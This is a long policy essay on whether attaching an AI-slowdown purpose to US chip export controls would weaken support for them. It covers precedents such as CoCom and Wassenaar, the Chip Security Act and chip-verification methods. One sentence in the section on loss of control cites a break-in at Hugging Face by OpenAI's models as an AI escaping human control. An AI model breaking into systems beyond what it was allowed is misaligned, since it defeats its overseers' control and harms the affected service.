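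In the model, the controls keep working for two and a half years, which is optimistic. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that they can delay China's progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead. If Chinese chipmakers caught up after one year and the rival returned to full pace, the leader at half pace would keep its lead for about 23 months instead of 30. Theft of an American model could end the lead at once. The model is also too pessimistic in one respect, because a rival that learns partly by distilling American models would have less to copy if those models improved more slowly.

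The lead is also hard to define. Bauschard points out that a country can be ahead on the hardest mathematics problems and behind in robots, factories or the use of AI in hospitals.

### Agreement among the companies

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours that the industry should pace frontier AI development, and promised to bring in evaluators as Anthropic had. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) recounts that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Musk's company xAI had been absent from the July staff statement, so his support was new. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed.

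Parekh adds Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, to those who said yes. His support is weak evidence against the prediction that large cloud companies would oppose a slowdown because they could lose training contracts. It is weak because he had agreed to a general idea, and the prediction was about a rule that would make Microsoft count its customers' calculations and cut some customers off.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang disagreed, but Parekh dates his remarks to two days before the essay, so he was objecting to calls for a slowdown in general. Mark Zuckerberg had argued in August that any policy delaying American models, even by a month, could let foreign ones race ahead. Huang's position was predictable from Nvidia's interests, while the developers that would have to slow down mostly supported pacing.

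The companies' support for pacing may have been weak. Grech noted on September 17 that neither Altman nor Musk had said anything more in defense of pacing after President Trump attacked it. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, explain that the companies had not agreed on what they would slow. It could be the abilities of new models, the computing power used for research, or the share of a company's resources that goes into new systems instead of existing ones.

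The essay also failed to win over some people who want AI companies restrained. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincerely concerned but argues that every part of the plan favors Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks evaluators who depend on a company for their desks and access will end up wanting jobs there. Supporters of regulation such as Karpf want the government to write the rules. If Congress adopted a halt purpose that the leading AI companies had helped draft, it could lose some of the people the purpose was meant to attract.

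### The charge of helping China

Trump rejected the idea the same weekend. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, and blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen. On September 14 he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and presented pacing as a gift to China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Conservative writers made the same case at greater length. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. The Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) insulted Amodei by calling him an "effective altruist", after the charitable movement that has paid for much AI safety work. The most careful reply was The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), by Geoffrey Douglas, who thought that Amodei might be right about the danger. He objected that the United States would have to hold back before it could know whether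 China would do the same. He doubted that controls could protect against that risk, since smugglers would still get chips into China and Chinese companies could still rent computers abroad or steal the models.

Someone who thinks that slowing down would give China the lead has even more reason to keep Nvidia's best chips from Chinese developers, so none of this is an argument for selling chips to China. Trump attacked the idea of slowing AI development, and a Republican could agree with him completely and still vote for the AI OVERWATCH Act.

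The White House also went further than Trump's words suggested. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) credits it with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He adds that a White House accord on superintelligence had since recommended industry-wide steps similar to the embedded evaluators he proposed. The administration apparently could accept some pacing measures even after Trump had called the idea a conspiracy, but it did not accept a slower pace as a goal.

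### Beijing's reply

China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering". Its commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan. The Global Times, a state newspaper, quoted three Chinese researchers who expanded on these criticisms. One of them, Xiang Ligang, said that Amodei admitted he would eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead over it.

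That criticism is self-interested, but it identifies a real difficulty in joining the two purposes. The chip ban protects the lead, which makes the second step of Amodei's plan safer, but it also makes the third step harder because it gives Beijing a reason to refuse. Bauschard adds that Chinese leaders who saw an overwhelming American lead coming might act before it became permanent, for instance against Taiwan.

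Leicht and Singer expect that Beijing's position could change once Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. By contrast, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. This threat works only if Washington is willing to withdraw it once China agrees, and hawks would resist giving up chip controls.

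Among allied leaders, Andy Burnham took up the safety theme in November with his proposed Manchester Compact, but without a halt or chip controls.

### The chip bills before and after the essay

If linking chip controls to an AI slowdown reduces support for the controls, some backers should have become less willing to defend the bills after September 12. The two months after that date are the best period to examine, because the scandal over Huang and Megaspeed had not yet broken.

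| Period | Support for the bills | Opposition to them |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 11 | Senior senators put three bills in their proposed defense amendment; conservative groups urge House leaders to keep them | The administration and the technology industry |
| September 12 to early November | Schumer, Warren and Kim press Trump on chip controls during Xi's visit; the three bills stay in the proposed amendment | Nvidia and AMD lobby the White House and Commerce |
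| From about November 11 | Schumer backs all three bills, Johnson favors limits on China, and Scott wants the bills in the defense bill | The administration declines to comment; the industry and the Dutch government still object |

No sponsor or organized supporter appears to have withdrawn from any of the bills after the essay or cited it as a reason to support them. Legislators who favored chip controls kept talking about China's military.

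The opponents' behavior is more surprising. In 2025 Nvidia had called even the GAIN AI Act the work of "doomers". In September 2026 the head of a leading AI company asked for slower development and tighter chip controls in the same text, so opponents could easily have accused the bills' sponsors of carrying out his plan. Yet when Nvidia and AMD lobbied against the bills later that month, their reported arguments were about lost sales and the growth of Chinese chipmakers. They may have made that accusation in private, or seen no need for it because the administration already opposed the bills.

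Nothing in these months therefore suggests that the association seriously harmed the bills, but this was a weak test. Amodei had no vote in Congress and changed nothing in any bill, so sponsors could ignore him. His main argument for the chip ban was also the danger of a Chinese lead, which the sponsors already accepted. Anthropic had been making that case to the Senate since 2025, and hawks could accept its help on chips while rejecting its views on pacing.

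Two months is also a short time, and Congress spent part of it campaigning for the midterms. The Senate did not vote on the bills, so a senator whose support had privately weakened had no vote in which to show it.

Support rose after the scandal broke. Within about a month, the Speaker of the House and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had both endorsed tighter limits. The essay had been public for two months by then without visibly changing either one's position.

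The rise still doesn't rule out that the essay did damage. For example, the bills would have seven more Senate supporters in December than in September if the essay had lost them three votes and the scandal had gained them ten, or if the essay had lost them none and the scandal had gained them seven. The election result and the new remote-access rule came in the same few weeks, which makes the causes even harder to separate.

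Amodei has meanwhile put the two aims into different documents. In his November essay he proposed a law on frontier AI with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The proposal did not include chip controls, which he mentioned only when restating the earlier plan to negotiate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". In the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that by December he was willing to support a pause, but only if it was a verifiable global freeze that included China.

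## What happened when earlier export controls gained a second purpose

Governments have added new purposes to export controls that began as security measures, although nobody added a halt purpose to a chip control in 2026. In each case we can see who objected, what they won, and whether they also turned against the original controls.

### CoCom and the Soviet gas pipeline

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. West presents it as a precedent for today's chip bills. The members kept shared lists of weapons, nuclear items and dual-use goods, and any member could veto another's request to sell a listed item. CoCom was not based on a treaty, so it worked only as long as the governments kept agreeing.

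The United States and its allies mostly agreed on restricting military goods. Many American officials also wanted to weaken the whole Soviet economy, but the allies resisted because they needed the trade. In 1954 Britain led a successful push to shorten the main embargo list by about a third. During the Korean War, the United States and its allies had also adopted stricter limits for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the extra limits in 1957 and most of the other allies followed, while the United States kept its own embargo on China. They all kept restricting exports of strategic goods to both countries.

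The most open dispute was over a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline. On June 18, 1982, he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that made equipment under American licenses, even if they had already signed contracts. The United States claimed authority over these foreign goods partly because they contained American technology, much as it now does under the foreign direct product rule.

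Reagan wanted to punish Moscow for its part in the Polish crackdown. Some of his officials also wanted to deny the Soviet Union gas revenue and keep Europe from depending on Soviet energy. The allies had joined CoCom to keep military technology out of Soviet hands, and most of them did not think a gas pipeline was a military matter.

France ordered the local subsidiary of Dresser Industries, a Texas company, to deliver its compressors. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid several companies to obey the American order, and the European Community protested that the order broke international law. Washington responded by restricting the companies' access to American goods. Even Margaret Thatcher, usually Reagan's closest ally, publicly objected to his interference with existing contracts. Europeans also complained that Reagan was asking their manufacturers for a sacrifice he would not ask of American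 farmers. He had ended an American embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981, and six weeks after he widened the pipeline ban, he extended the grain agreement for another year.

Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions on November 13, less than five months after widening them. He announced that the allies would study their trade with the East together and strengthen CoCom, though the French government denied being a party to any deal. In 1984 the CoCom members agreed on tighter limits for computers and telecommunications equipment. Worsening relations with Moscow probably made them more willing. Still, the dispute did not end the allies' support for strategic controls. CoCom closed in 1994 because the Soviet bloc no longer existed.

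### The controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996 and has about 40 members, including Russia. Unlike CoCom, it targets no particular country, and members cannot veto each other's exports (Carnegie Endowment, 2016). All members must agree before an item is added to the shared list, and each government then applies the list through its own law. Under its founding document, the arrangement is meant to prevent military buildups that threaten stability.

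The controls gained a second purpose after the Arab Spring uprisings began in late 2010 and activists learned that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with Western software. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* recounts how civil-society groups then pressed the British government to restrict such sales. In December 2013, the Wassenaar members adopted British and French proposals to add two kinds of surveillance technology to the list. One was "intrusion software", which gets into a computer or phone undetected and can monitor or control it.

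The drafters tried to protect researchers who study malicious code by controlling only the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technology for developing it, not the software itself. But people who defend computers use much the same tools as people who attack them. A security company hired to test a bank's defenses breaks in with software similar to what spies use. A researcher in Texas who finds a flaw in a German product may have to show the manufacturer how to exploit it. A contributor to The Hill argued that the text would have required licenses for nearly anyone whose defensive work involved such exports.

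When BIS proposed an American version in May 2015, it received nearly 300 comments, many fiercely critical. The journalist Karen Epper Hoffman reported that few issues had united security companies, researchers and lawmakers so completely. BIS shelved the proposal, although the other members had already put the controls into national law, according to The Hill.

In February 2016 the Obama administration decided to renegotiate the controls themselves, as SC Magazine describes. That December the other members agreed to minor wording changes but refused the main American requests, SecurityWeek reported. A year later they accepted exemptions for disclosing software flaws and responding to attacks, and narrowed the control on software. Researchers, industry and the White House cybersecurity coordinator welcomed the new text, according to CyberScoop. The American rule took effect in March 2022,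 more than eight years after the members first agreed on the controls.

The researchers mostly accepted the aim of keeping spyware from dictators but wanted their own work exempted. Wassenaar's members could exempt it without giving up that aim. No member left over the dispute, and in 2019 the members added two more kinds of surveillance equipment to the control list. A similar compromise would not work for a halt purpose, because the American developers who would want an exemption are the ones a halt has to restrain.

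### The European Union's human rights grounds

The same surveillance scandals affected the EU's regulation on dual-use exports, which takes its control list mainly from Wassenaar and three similar groups. The regulation already allowed a member state to control an unlisted item for human rights reasons. In September 2016 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed to make human rights a main ground for controls across the EU. Bromley and Brockmann (2021), in *Implementing the 2021 Recast of the EU Dual-Use Regulation*, identify four changes in the proposal:

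- a wider definition of dual-use items that included surveillance technology
- a "catch-all" control on unlisted surveillance items that buyers might use for serious abuses
- an EU list of surveillance items that Wassenaar did not cover
- human rights language in the criteria for deciding on licenses

The European Parliament supported the plan in January 2018 by 571 votes to 29. Industry objected most to the catch-all, because exporters would have had to investigate how their customers might use a product. *The EU's dual-use export control and human rights risks* (Kanetake, 2019) reports that before the Commission published its proposal, the main German industry federation had argued that companies were "not in a position to take political decisions". The federation wanted the EU to name the countries with records of systematic abuse. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2018) supported the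 aim of preventing serious violations but thought new rules should come from international agreements.

These companies wanted to protect their sales, but their objection was also reasonable. An exporter can check whether a device meets a technical threshold much more easily than it can predict whether a foreign police force will use a phone interceptor against kidnappers or journalists. Kanetake argues that purpose was the deeper problem, because officials and companies had built dual-use controls around military risks and saw human rights as a poor fit.

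The member states were divided. In January 2018, 11 of them, led by Germany and France, issued a working paper that Kanetake reads as clear dissent and SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, describes as qualified support. Both readings have some basis, because the 11 rejected the catch-all but were willing to control surveillance technology by listing it. In a second paper in May, nine states opposed a separate EU list as well. The Czech Republic, Italy and Poland signed both papers (Kanetake 2018, *The EU's Export Control of Cyber Surveillance Technology*). Leaked documents described in Moßbrucker's *Surveillance exports* show Sweden and Finland as the strongest opponents of the human rights rules.

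The final regulation, adopted in May 2021, kept the old definition of dual-use items. It included a catch-all, but with a narrower definition of surveillance technology and no explicit duty for companies to investigate their customers. If one state uses the catch-all on an unlisted item, the EU publishes the details only if every other state agrees. The new human rights language on licensing is in the preamble, which is not binding. The member states made concessions too, including on the catch-all and on public reporting of surveillance exports.

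The original security controls did not lose support, but the dispute delayed their revision. Bromley, Brockmann and Maletta identify the human rights rules for surveillance exports as the most contentious of the issues that slowed the negotiations, in *Developments in the European Union's dual-use and arms trade controls*. This also delayed until 2021 unrelated changes in the same text that governments and exporters wanted, such as simpler licenses for transfers within a company and better cooperation on enforcement. Since then the EU has kept extending its security controls. In September 2026 the Commission added chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips to the list, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

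The human rights purpose itself has had a modest effect. In 2024 member states authorized 293 exports of surveillance items and refused 13, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The refusals may understate the effect, since companies that expect a refusal may not apply. But Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) found that member states still routinely license exports of surveillance technology to governments with records of abuse, citing exports from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan and from Poland to Rwanda as examples.

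Those exports were hard to find because, under guidelines that the Commission issued in 2024, states report the types of items and the destinations separately. The public usually cannot tell which technology went where. The Commission told Human Rights Watch that so few companies export these items that fuller figures might identify the companies. The campaigners therefore lost part of the second purpose they had won in law when officials decided how to carry it out.

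### American human rights grounds

The United States added human rights to its own export controls with much less trouble. Since the late 1970s it has required licenses to export police equipment to many countries, partly to keep the equipment from repressive governments. In October 2019, under Trump, BIS added 28 Chinese government bodies and companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organizations. BIS accused the 28 of taking part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. They included Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras, and SenseTime, which develops facial recognition.

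The Biden administration went further. In 2021 BIS listed NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes Pegasus spyware. In 2023 BIS changed its rules to make protecting human rights an explicit ground for listing a foreign organization. That year, more than 20 other governments also endorsed a voluntary code on using export controls to protect human rights.

Adding the second purpose seems to have been a success, at least in that it did not divide supporters of the security controls. China hawks welcomed another reason to restrict Chinese technology companies, and people who cared mainly about the Uyghurs gained a reason to support export controls. BIS cited human rights abuses in its first chip rule, in October 2022, so the chip controls have had a second purpose from the beginning.

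The second purpose was easy to accept partly because BIS chose the targets. American exporters lost the customers that BIS named, but they did not have to judge every foreign police force themselves, which European exporters feared they would have to do. Most of the important targets were also in China, so both purposes usually applied to the same buyers. A halt purpose would overlap with the security purpose only when the developer was Chinese.

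### Revenue and trade bargaining

The second Trump administration added two purposes, trade bargaining and revenue, that gave officials reasons to allow sales. In July 2025, after lobbying by Jensen Huang, it agreed to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected the decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licenses. He said he had first asked Nvidia for 20 percent.

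According to Phenomenal World, security experts and former officials of the first Trump administration had already written to Lutnick to call the renewed sales "a strategic misstep". The 15 percent payment gave critics a second argument: if the H20 would help the Chinese military, the payment would not make it less dangerous, and if it would not, there was no security reason to restrict it.

Legislators in both parties made this point about credibility. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, warned that the government would now have an incentive to license sales that improved Chinese AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, said the arrangement suggested to China and American allies that US security principles were negotiable for the right fee.

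The payments also had a doubtful legal basis. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 Act bars the government from charging a fee to consider a license application. Weeks after Trump confirmed the deal, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a rule to carry it out. For the H200, the administration charged its tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to China, making it formally an import tax.

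The first arrangement can't have raised much money. Lutnick had said in an interview that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. According to Phenomenal World, this angered Chinese officials so much that they quickly told developers not to buy the H20.

Chatham House argues that these reversals make it hard for companies and governments in the chip supply chain to plan, especially in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. It also advises US-aligned countries to be careful about relying on AI infrastructure they don't control. It criticizes Biden's policies as well as Trump's, so the payments are only part of the problem.

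The new purposes weakened the controls, since China could buy chips that the government had previously denied it. Support for controls in Congress did not fall. Many legislators concluded that they could not leave decisions about sales to the president, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block sales he had approved. A halt purpose would give officials a reason to refuse licenses, so it would not weaken the controls in the same way. But it would face the suspicion, which the payments have made more plausible, that Washington uses "security" to mean whatever it currently wants.

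### What carries over to a halt purpose

In these cases, the amount of resistance depended largely on who faced new limits.

| Second purpose | Who faced new limits | What happened to the original controls |
|---|---|---|
| Economic pressure on the Soviet bloc | European companies with Soviet customers | Allies kept them and later tightened them |
| Human rights, in Wassenaar | Spyware makers and, at first, security researchers | Members kept them |
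| Human rights, in the EU | Makers of surveillance technology | Governments kept them, but their revision was slow |
| Human rights, in the United States | Companies selling to organizations that BIS named | No visible loss of support |
| Revenue and trade bargaining | Almost nobody | The president loosened them, and Congress tried to tighten them |

The table gives some support to the view that a halt purpose would do little harm. Companies and governments fought the additions they disliked but did not abandon the security controls. BIS's existing limits on chip sales to China would probably survive a failed attempt to add a halt purpose, just as CoCom survived the pipeline dispute.

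However, none of these purposes threatened the controlled industry's main home market. A European spyware company that lost a customer in Azerbaijan could still sell to police forces at home. Dresser would have lost a Soviet order but kept its American customers. In the EU, surveillance items made up only about 0.2 percent of dual-use authorizations and notifications in 2024, yet the fight over them helped delay the regulation for years. A halt would restrict the largest American buyers of the most advanced American chips, so the resistance in these cases is probably closer to the minimum a halt would face than to the average.

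The Wassenaar dispute is the closest precedent for a domestic threat to the controls. American security companies feared that a proposed rule would disrupt their ordinary work, including sharing technical details with foreign colleagues in the same office. They persuaded their government to shelve the rule and reopen an international agreement it had already accepted. Chipmakers and cloud companies have far more money than those security companies had, and a halt would cost them much more.

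A halt purpose might also have stronger supporters than the earlier purposes did. The human rights rules protected dissidents who lived abroad and could not vote in Europe or the United States. People who fear advanced AI think it endangers them and their families, and many of them vote in American elections. They could mount a larger and more persistent campaign than any in these cases, although much of the public support so far is for rules milder than a halt.

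Allies might find a halt purpose more credible than the pipeline ban in one respect. Reagan lost sympathy by protecting American grain sales while he restricted European sales of pipeline equipment. A government that actually stopped its own AI developers first could not face the same charge, but a halt that stopped European developers and exempted American military projects would revive the complaint.

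The precedents are less reassuring about the chip bills now in Congress. Opponents of the human rights and pipeline measures could attack the addition and leave the existing controls in force. If a sponsor adds a halt purpose to a bill that has not yet passed, the easiest way to block it may be to block the whole bill. The EU's old regulation stayed in force during the four-plus years between the Commission's proposal and a compromise. A bill in Congress expires after two years at most, and if it expired, its new China controls would not take effect.

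## Ways to add the capacity to halt, and what each does to support

A sponsor who doesn't want to risk a chip bill on a halt purpose has other options. The capacity to halt could come from controls that never mention it, from another law, or from a purpose that security-minded legislators might accept. Four designs cover most of the possibilities:

- **Security-only controls:** Congress tightens the chip controls because of China, and officials could later use the same records and checks in a halt.
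- **A halt purpose in the statute:** Congress adds a halt to the purposes listed in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.
- **A separate halt law:** Congress passes another law that lets officials order a halt and, under set conditions, use data from export and cloud rules.
- **A loss-of-control purpose:** Congress or BIS treats losing human control of AI as a security threat in itself.

### What the Chip Security Act would provide

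The Chip Security Act shows how much a control justified only by security might contribute to a halt. Its lead sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan, offered a heavily revised version for the defense bill on June 28, 2026. Negotiators had not released the final defense bill by December 4, so the details may still change.

The version in Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data center chips sent abroad. The mechanism must reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to China or another country of concern. It could be an on-site audit, a statement from a trusted American company that controls the chips, or a "ping" that checks a chip's location over the internet. Commerce could also accept other methods and set different requirements for different regions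 and companies.

In a ping check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. The chip signs the reply with its own cryptographic key, so another machine can't answer for it. Signals travel through fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within five milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,000 kilometers, so the chip must be within 500 kilometers. That rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometers away. A slow reply may only mean a slow network, so it is a reason to investigate, not proof of smuggling.

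Huizenga's text would also let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. In a halt, officials could use that record to find a large cluster in Malaysia and the company running it, but not a cluster in Texas, because the requirements do not apply to chips in the United States.

The text neither mandates nor clearly forbids remote disabling. Under one clause, nothing in the section may be construed "to direct the Secretary to" require a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. That is weaker than barring Commerce from requiring them. Commerce could later require "enhanced" mechanisms after studying ways to prevent unauthorized use, and its lawyers might argue that these could include a shut-off. Nvidia's lawyers would reply that Congress had plainly signaled it didn't want one.

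The original bill was more useful for a halt, as a comparison with Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* of May 2025 shows.

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year, after public consultation |
| Accepted methods | Location verification for every exported chip | Audits, company statements, pings or other methods |
| Checking what chips compute | Commerce must study it | Not mentioned |
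| Altering how smuggled chips work | Commerce must study it | Not mentioned |
| Aims of later requirements | Include any security or foreign policy objective | Mainly catching diversion and keeping the American technology lead |
| Adopting later requirements | Commerce must, if it finds them appropriate | Commerce may |
| Kill switch | Not named | Commerce is not directed to require one |

The revisions removed most of what a halt would need. The drafters were probably responding to complaints about cost, security and foreign customers' trust, since hardly anyone was discussing the bill as a way to halt AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated July 15, made one of the main concessions early by listing audits and company certifications as alternatives to pings. The bill softened again in 2026. The March version called for reliable verification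 "to the maximum extent practicable". By June, the requirement applied only as far as it was consistent with Commerce's recommendations, which must be cost-effective and protect American technology leadership.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the March version 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Supporters described it as a weapon in what FDD Action (2026) called a "global AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party". Ted Lieu, an original cosponsor, later proposed a power to shut AI down in a separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act.

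The concessions did not win over the Semiconductor Industry Association, which in March called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, the bill's Democratic co-lead, recalled that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview. Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests to confirm it.

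On November 30 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, adds that the company supported writing the new remote-access rule into law. Nvidia made this change at the height of the Huang scandal and more than a year after the first concessions, so the softer text can't be the main reason for it. But Nvidia had less reason to resist the softer text, because it could comply with software it already had.

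A security-only control has the best chance of becoming law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval leaders needed to add the three chip bills to the defense package. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version of the bill would need only about $12 million in appropriated spending through 2031.

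People who worry about AI safety want the bill to be stronger. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that audits only have to be "periodic", which would let an owner move incriminating chips before the auditors arrived. Rehman also fears some deadlines are too long, given how fast AI is advancing. Congress could fix both problems for security reasons alone.

### From locating chips to limiting what they do

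Researchers have proposed checks that go further. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) assesses ten methods that could be ready in about a year. Avellar and Grunewald rate ping-style location checks as highly effective and non-invasive, though less useful while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. They also propose random return requests, which would require an owner to send back a selected chip at short notice.

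Inspections have weaknesses too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men connected to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men replaced smuggled servers with non-working replicas that had copied serial numbers, and that one of them impersonated a law firm's assistant during an inspection.

The method closest to what a halt needs is an audit of how much computing power a cloud company has supplied to each customer. Avellar and Grunewald rate it moderately effective and relatively invasive. Such an audit could identify customers with enough chips for a frontier run but, like billing records, would not show whether they were training a model.

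A chip could also count its own calculations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a RAND finding that Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters for calculations, memory use and communication with other chips. Designers could add logic that enforces a maximum set by a license. In a more secure version, a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case would watch every instruction and data transfer, partly to avoid counting the same calculation twice. But nobody has built a working prototype.

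The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) shows how much more a strict global halt might require. Its inspectors could use tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and heat, and chips that an international council could disable. If the inspectors could not confirm what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

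These proposals offer little direct evidence about whether companies would accept them. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's CSET, argues that location checks would help enforcement at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends that companies start with whatever method they prefer, so that the industry can test several before BIS decides whether to require one. Avellar and Grunewald likewise favor methods that use existing technology and leave much of the work to private firms.

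Critics doubt even the location checks. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a chip in Singapore could be either running an American company's cloud service or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether buyers abroad would still trust American technology with such controls built in. That worry would grow if a chip could also count calculations or stop working. Nvidia has always refused to build a remote shut-off.

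### Writing a halt purpose into the 2018 Act

Adding a halt purpose to the 2018 Act would give officials a legal reason to refuse some exports. BIS could deny chips to a data center in Norway because its owner planned a frontier training run, even if the owner had no connection to China. But the amendment would not give BIS information about the run or power over an American company training at home.

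Pursuing this small gain would risk losing several approvals at once, including hawks' votes and Trump's signature. An amendment would also reopen the 2018 Act, so opponents could try to narrow other parts of it.

The new purpose might even weaken the China controls in court, because the act requires officials to further all of its objectives. A chipmaker challenging an ordinary China rule could argue that the rule did nothing to make a halt possible. Courts usually leave export policy to the executive, so the argument would probably fail, but drafters would have to address it.

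### Passing a separate halt law

A separate law, perhaps building on the AI Kill Switch Act, could cover American data centers directly. After the Department of Homeland Security ordered a shutdown, BIS would hand over its records of chips abroad, and cloud companies would report which customers were running large training jobs. Congress would have to create most of the domestic reporting requirements, because existing and proposed customer identification rules target foreigners.

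The main political advantage of a separate halt law is that it could fail without the chip controls failing too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip bill has an 80 percent chance of passing alone and a halt law has a 20 percent chance. If combining them in a must-pass bill gave the package a 25 percent chance, the halt powers' chance of passing would rise by five percentage points and the chip controls' chance would fall by 55. A halt supporter would have to value the halt powers more than 11 times as much as the chip controls to prefer the combined bill.

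The two laws would still affect each other, because the halt law would use data collected under the export control law. A cloud company might accept identity checks aimed at Chinese front companies, then fight them once a bill proposed using the results to stop its American customers. Drafters could reduce this problem by writing the halt law to require separate data collection on Americans and to use export records only for chips abroad.

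Lieu's two bills offer some encouragement. Congressional leaders agreed to put the Chip Security Act in the defense package despite his kill switch proposal. But the kill switch bill has not come close to passing and does not draw on chip records, so opponents have had little reason to connect the two.

### Treating loss of control as a security threat

Congress could instead let officials control exports to prevent AI systems from escaping human control and endangering national security. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is an example of this threat. BIS might not need a new law, since the 2018 Act already allows controls that help prevent attacks on critical infrastructure.

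With this purpose, BIS could make safety tests a condition of a chip license, or deny one to a buyer that had repeatedly lost control of its models. Andy Burnham's proposed compact uses similar language about human control. The Dutch and Japanese governments might also find this purpose easier to fit into their security laws than a stated wish to slow AI.

Support would depend largely on whose AI the purpose covered. Hawks could easily accept one limited to systems built by foreign adversaries, but it would add little to the existing China controls. Covering every developer would make the purpose more useful for a halt, but companies would suspect that officials meant to use it for one. The June order against Anthropic showed how far officials can stretch a security label. This design would also leave the same gaps as a halt purpose in the 2018 Act.

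Trump's response is hard to predict, because he attacked Amodei's essay but his White House later set up a hotline with China. He might accept accident prevention as a purpose if nobody presented it as a reason to go slower.

### Whether to state the purpose

Security-only controls are politically attractive partly because they don't mention a halt. Omitting that purpose may be dishonest when some supporters hope to use the controls for a halt.

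Silence about a halt purpose has practical risks. If a sponsor's private messages showed that a "China bill" was really meant to prepare a halt, opponents such as David Sacks would have proof of the hidden agenda they had alleged. That could also weaken support for honest chip controls, because allies and cloud companies would have reason to doubt the next security justification. Silence can also be unfair to legislators, because a senator who would have voted no or demanded limits cannot make that choice if the drafters conceal the use they care about most.

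Supporters can reply that they need not advertise every honest use of a tool. A city that installs water meters to bill households doesn't have to announce that the meters would also help ration water in a drought. Catching smugglers is reason enough to track chips, and the sponsors of the Chip Security Act appear to be sincere in giving that reason.

The reply is convincing as long as each feature is worth having for the stated purpose. If the city paid extra for meters with remote shut-off valves, residents could fairly ask why. Likewise, a sponsor whose chip-smuggling bill required a running total of calculations for American customers would be hiding something, because that total isn't needed to catch smugglers. A sponsor should also answer truthfully when a colleague asks whether officials could use the records in a halt.

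Some proponents have said from the start that location checks could do more than enforce export controls. A paper by Avellar and Grunewald, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), states in its abstract that the checks could help monitor future international agreements on AI. They see export controls as a chance to test the methods. IAPS's earlier report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, argued that the checks could "unlock new governance mechanisms" as well as help catch smugglers. Leaders still agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the defense package, though few of them are likely to have read either document.

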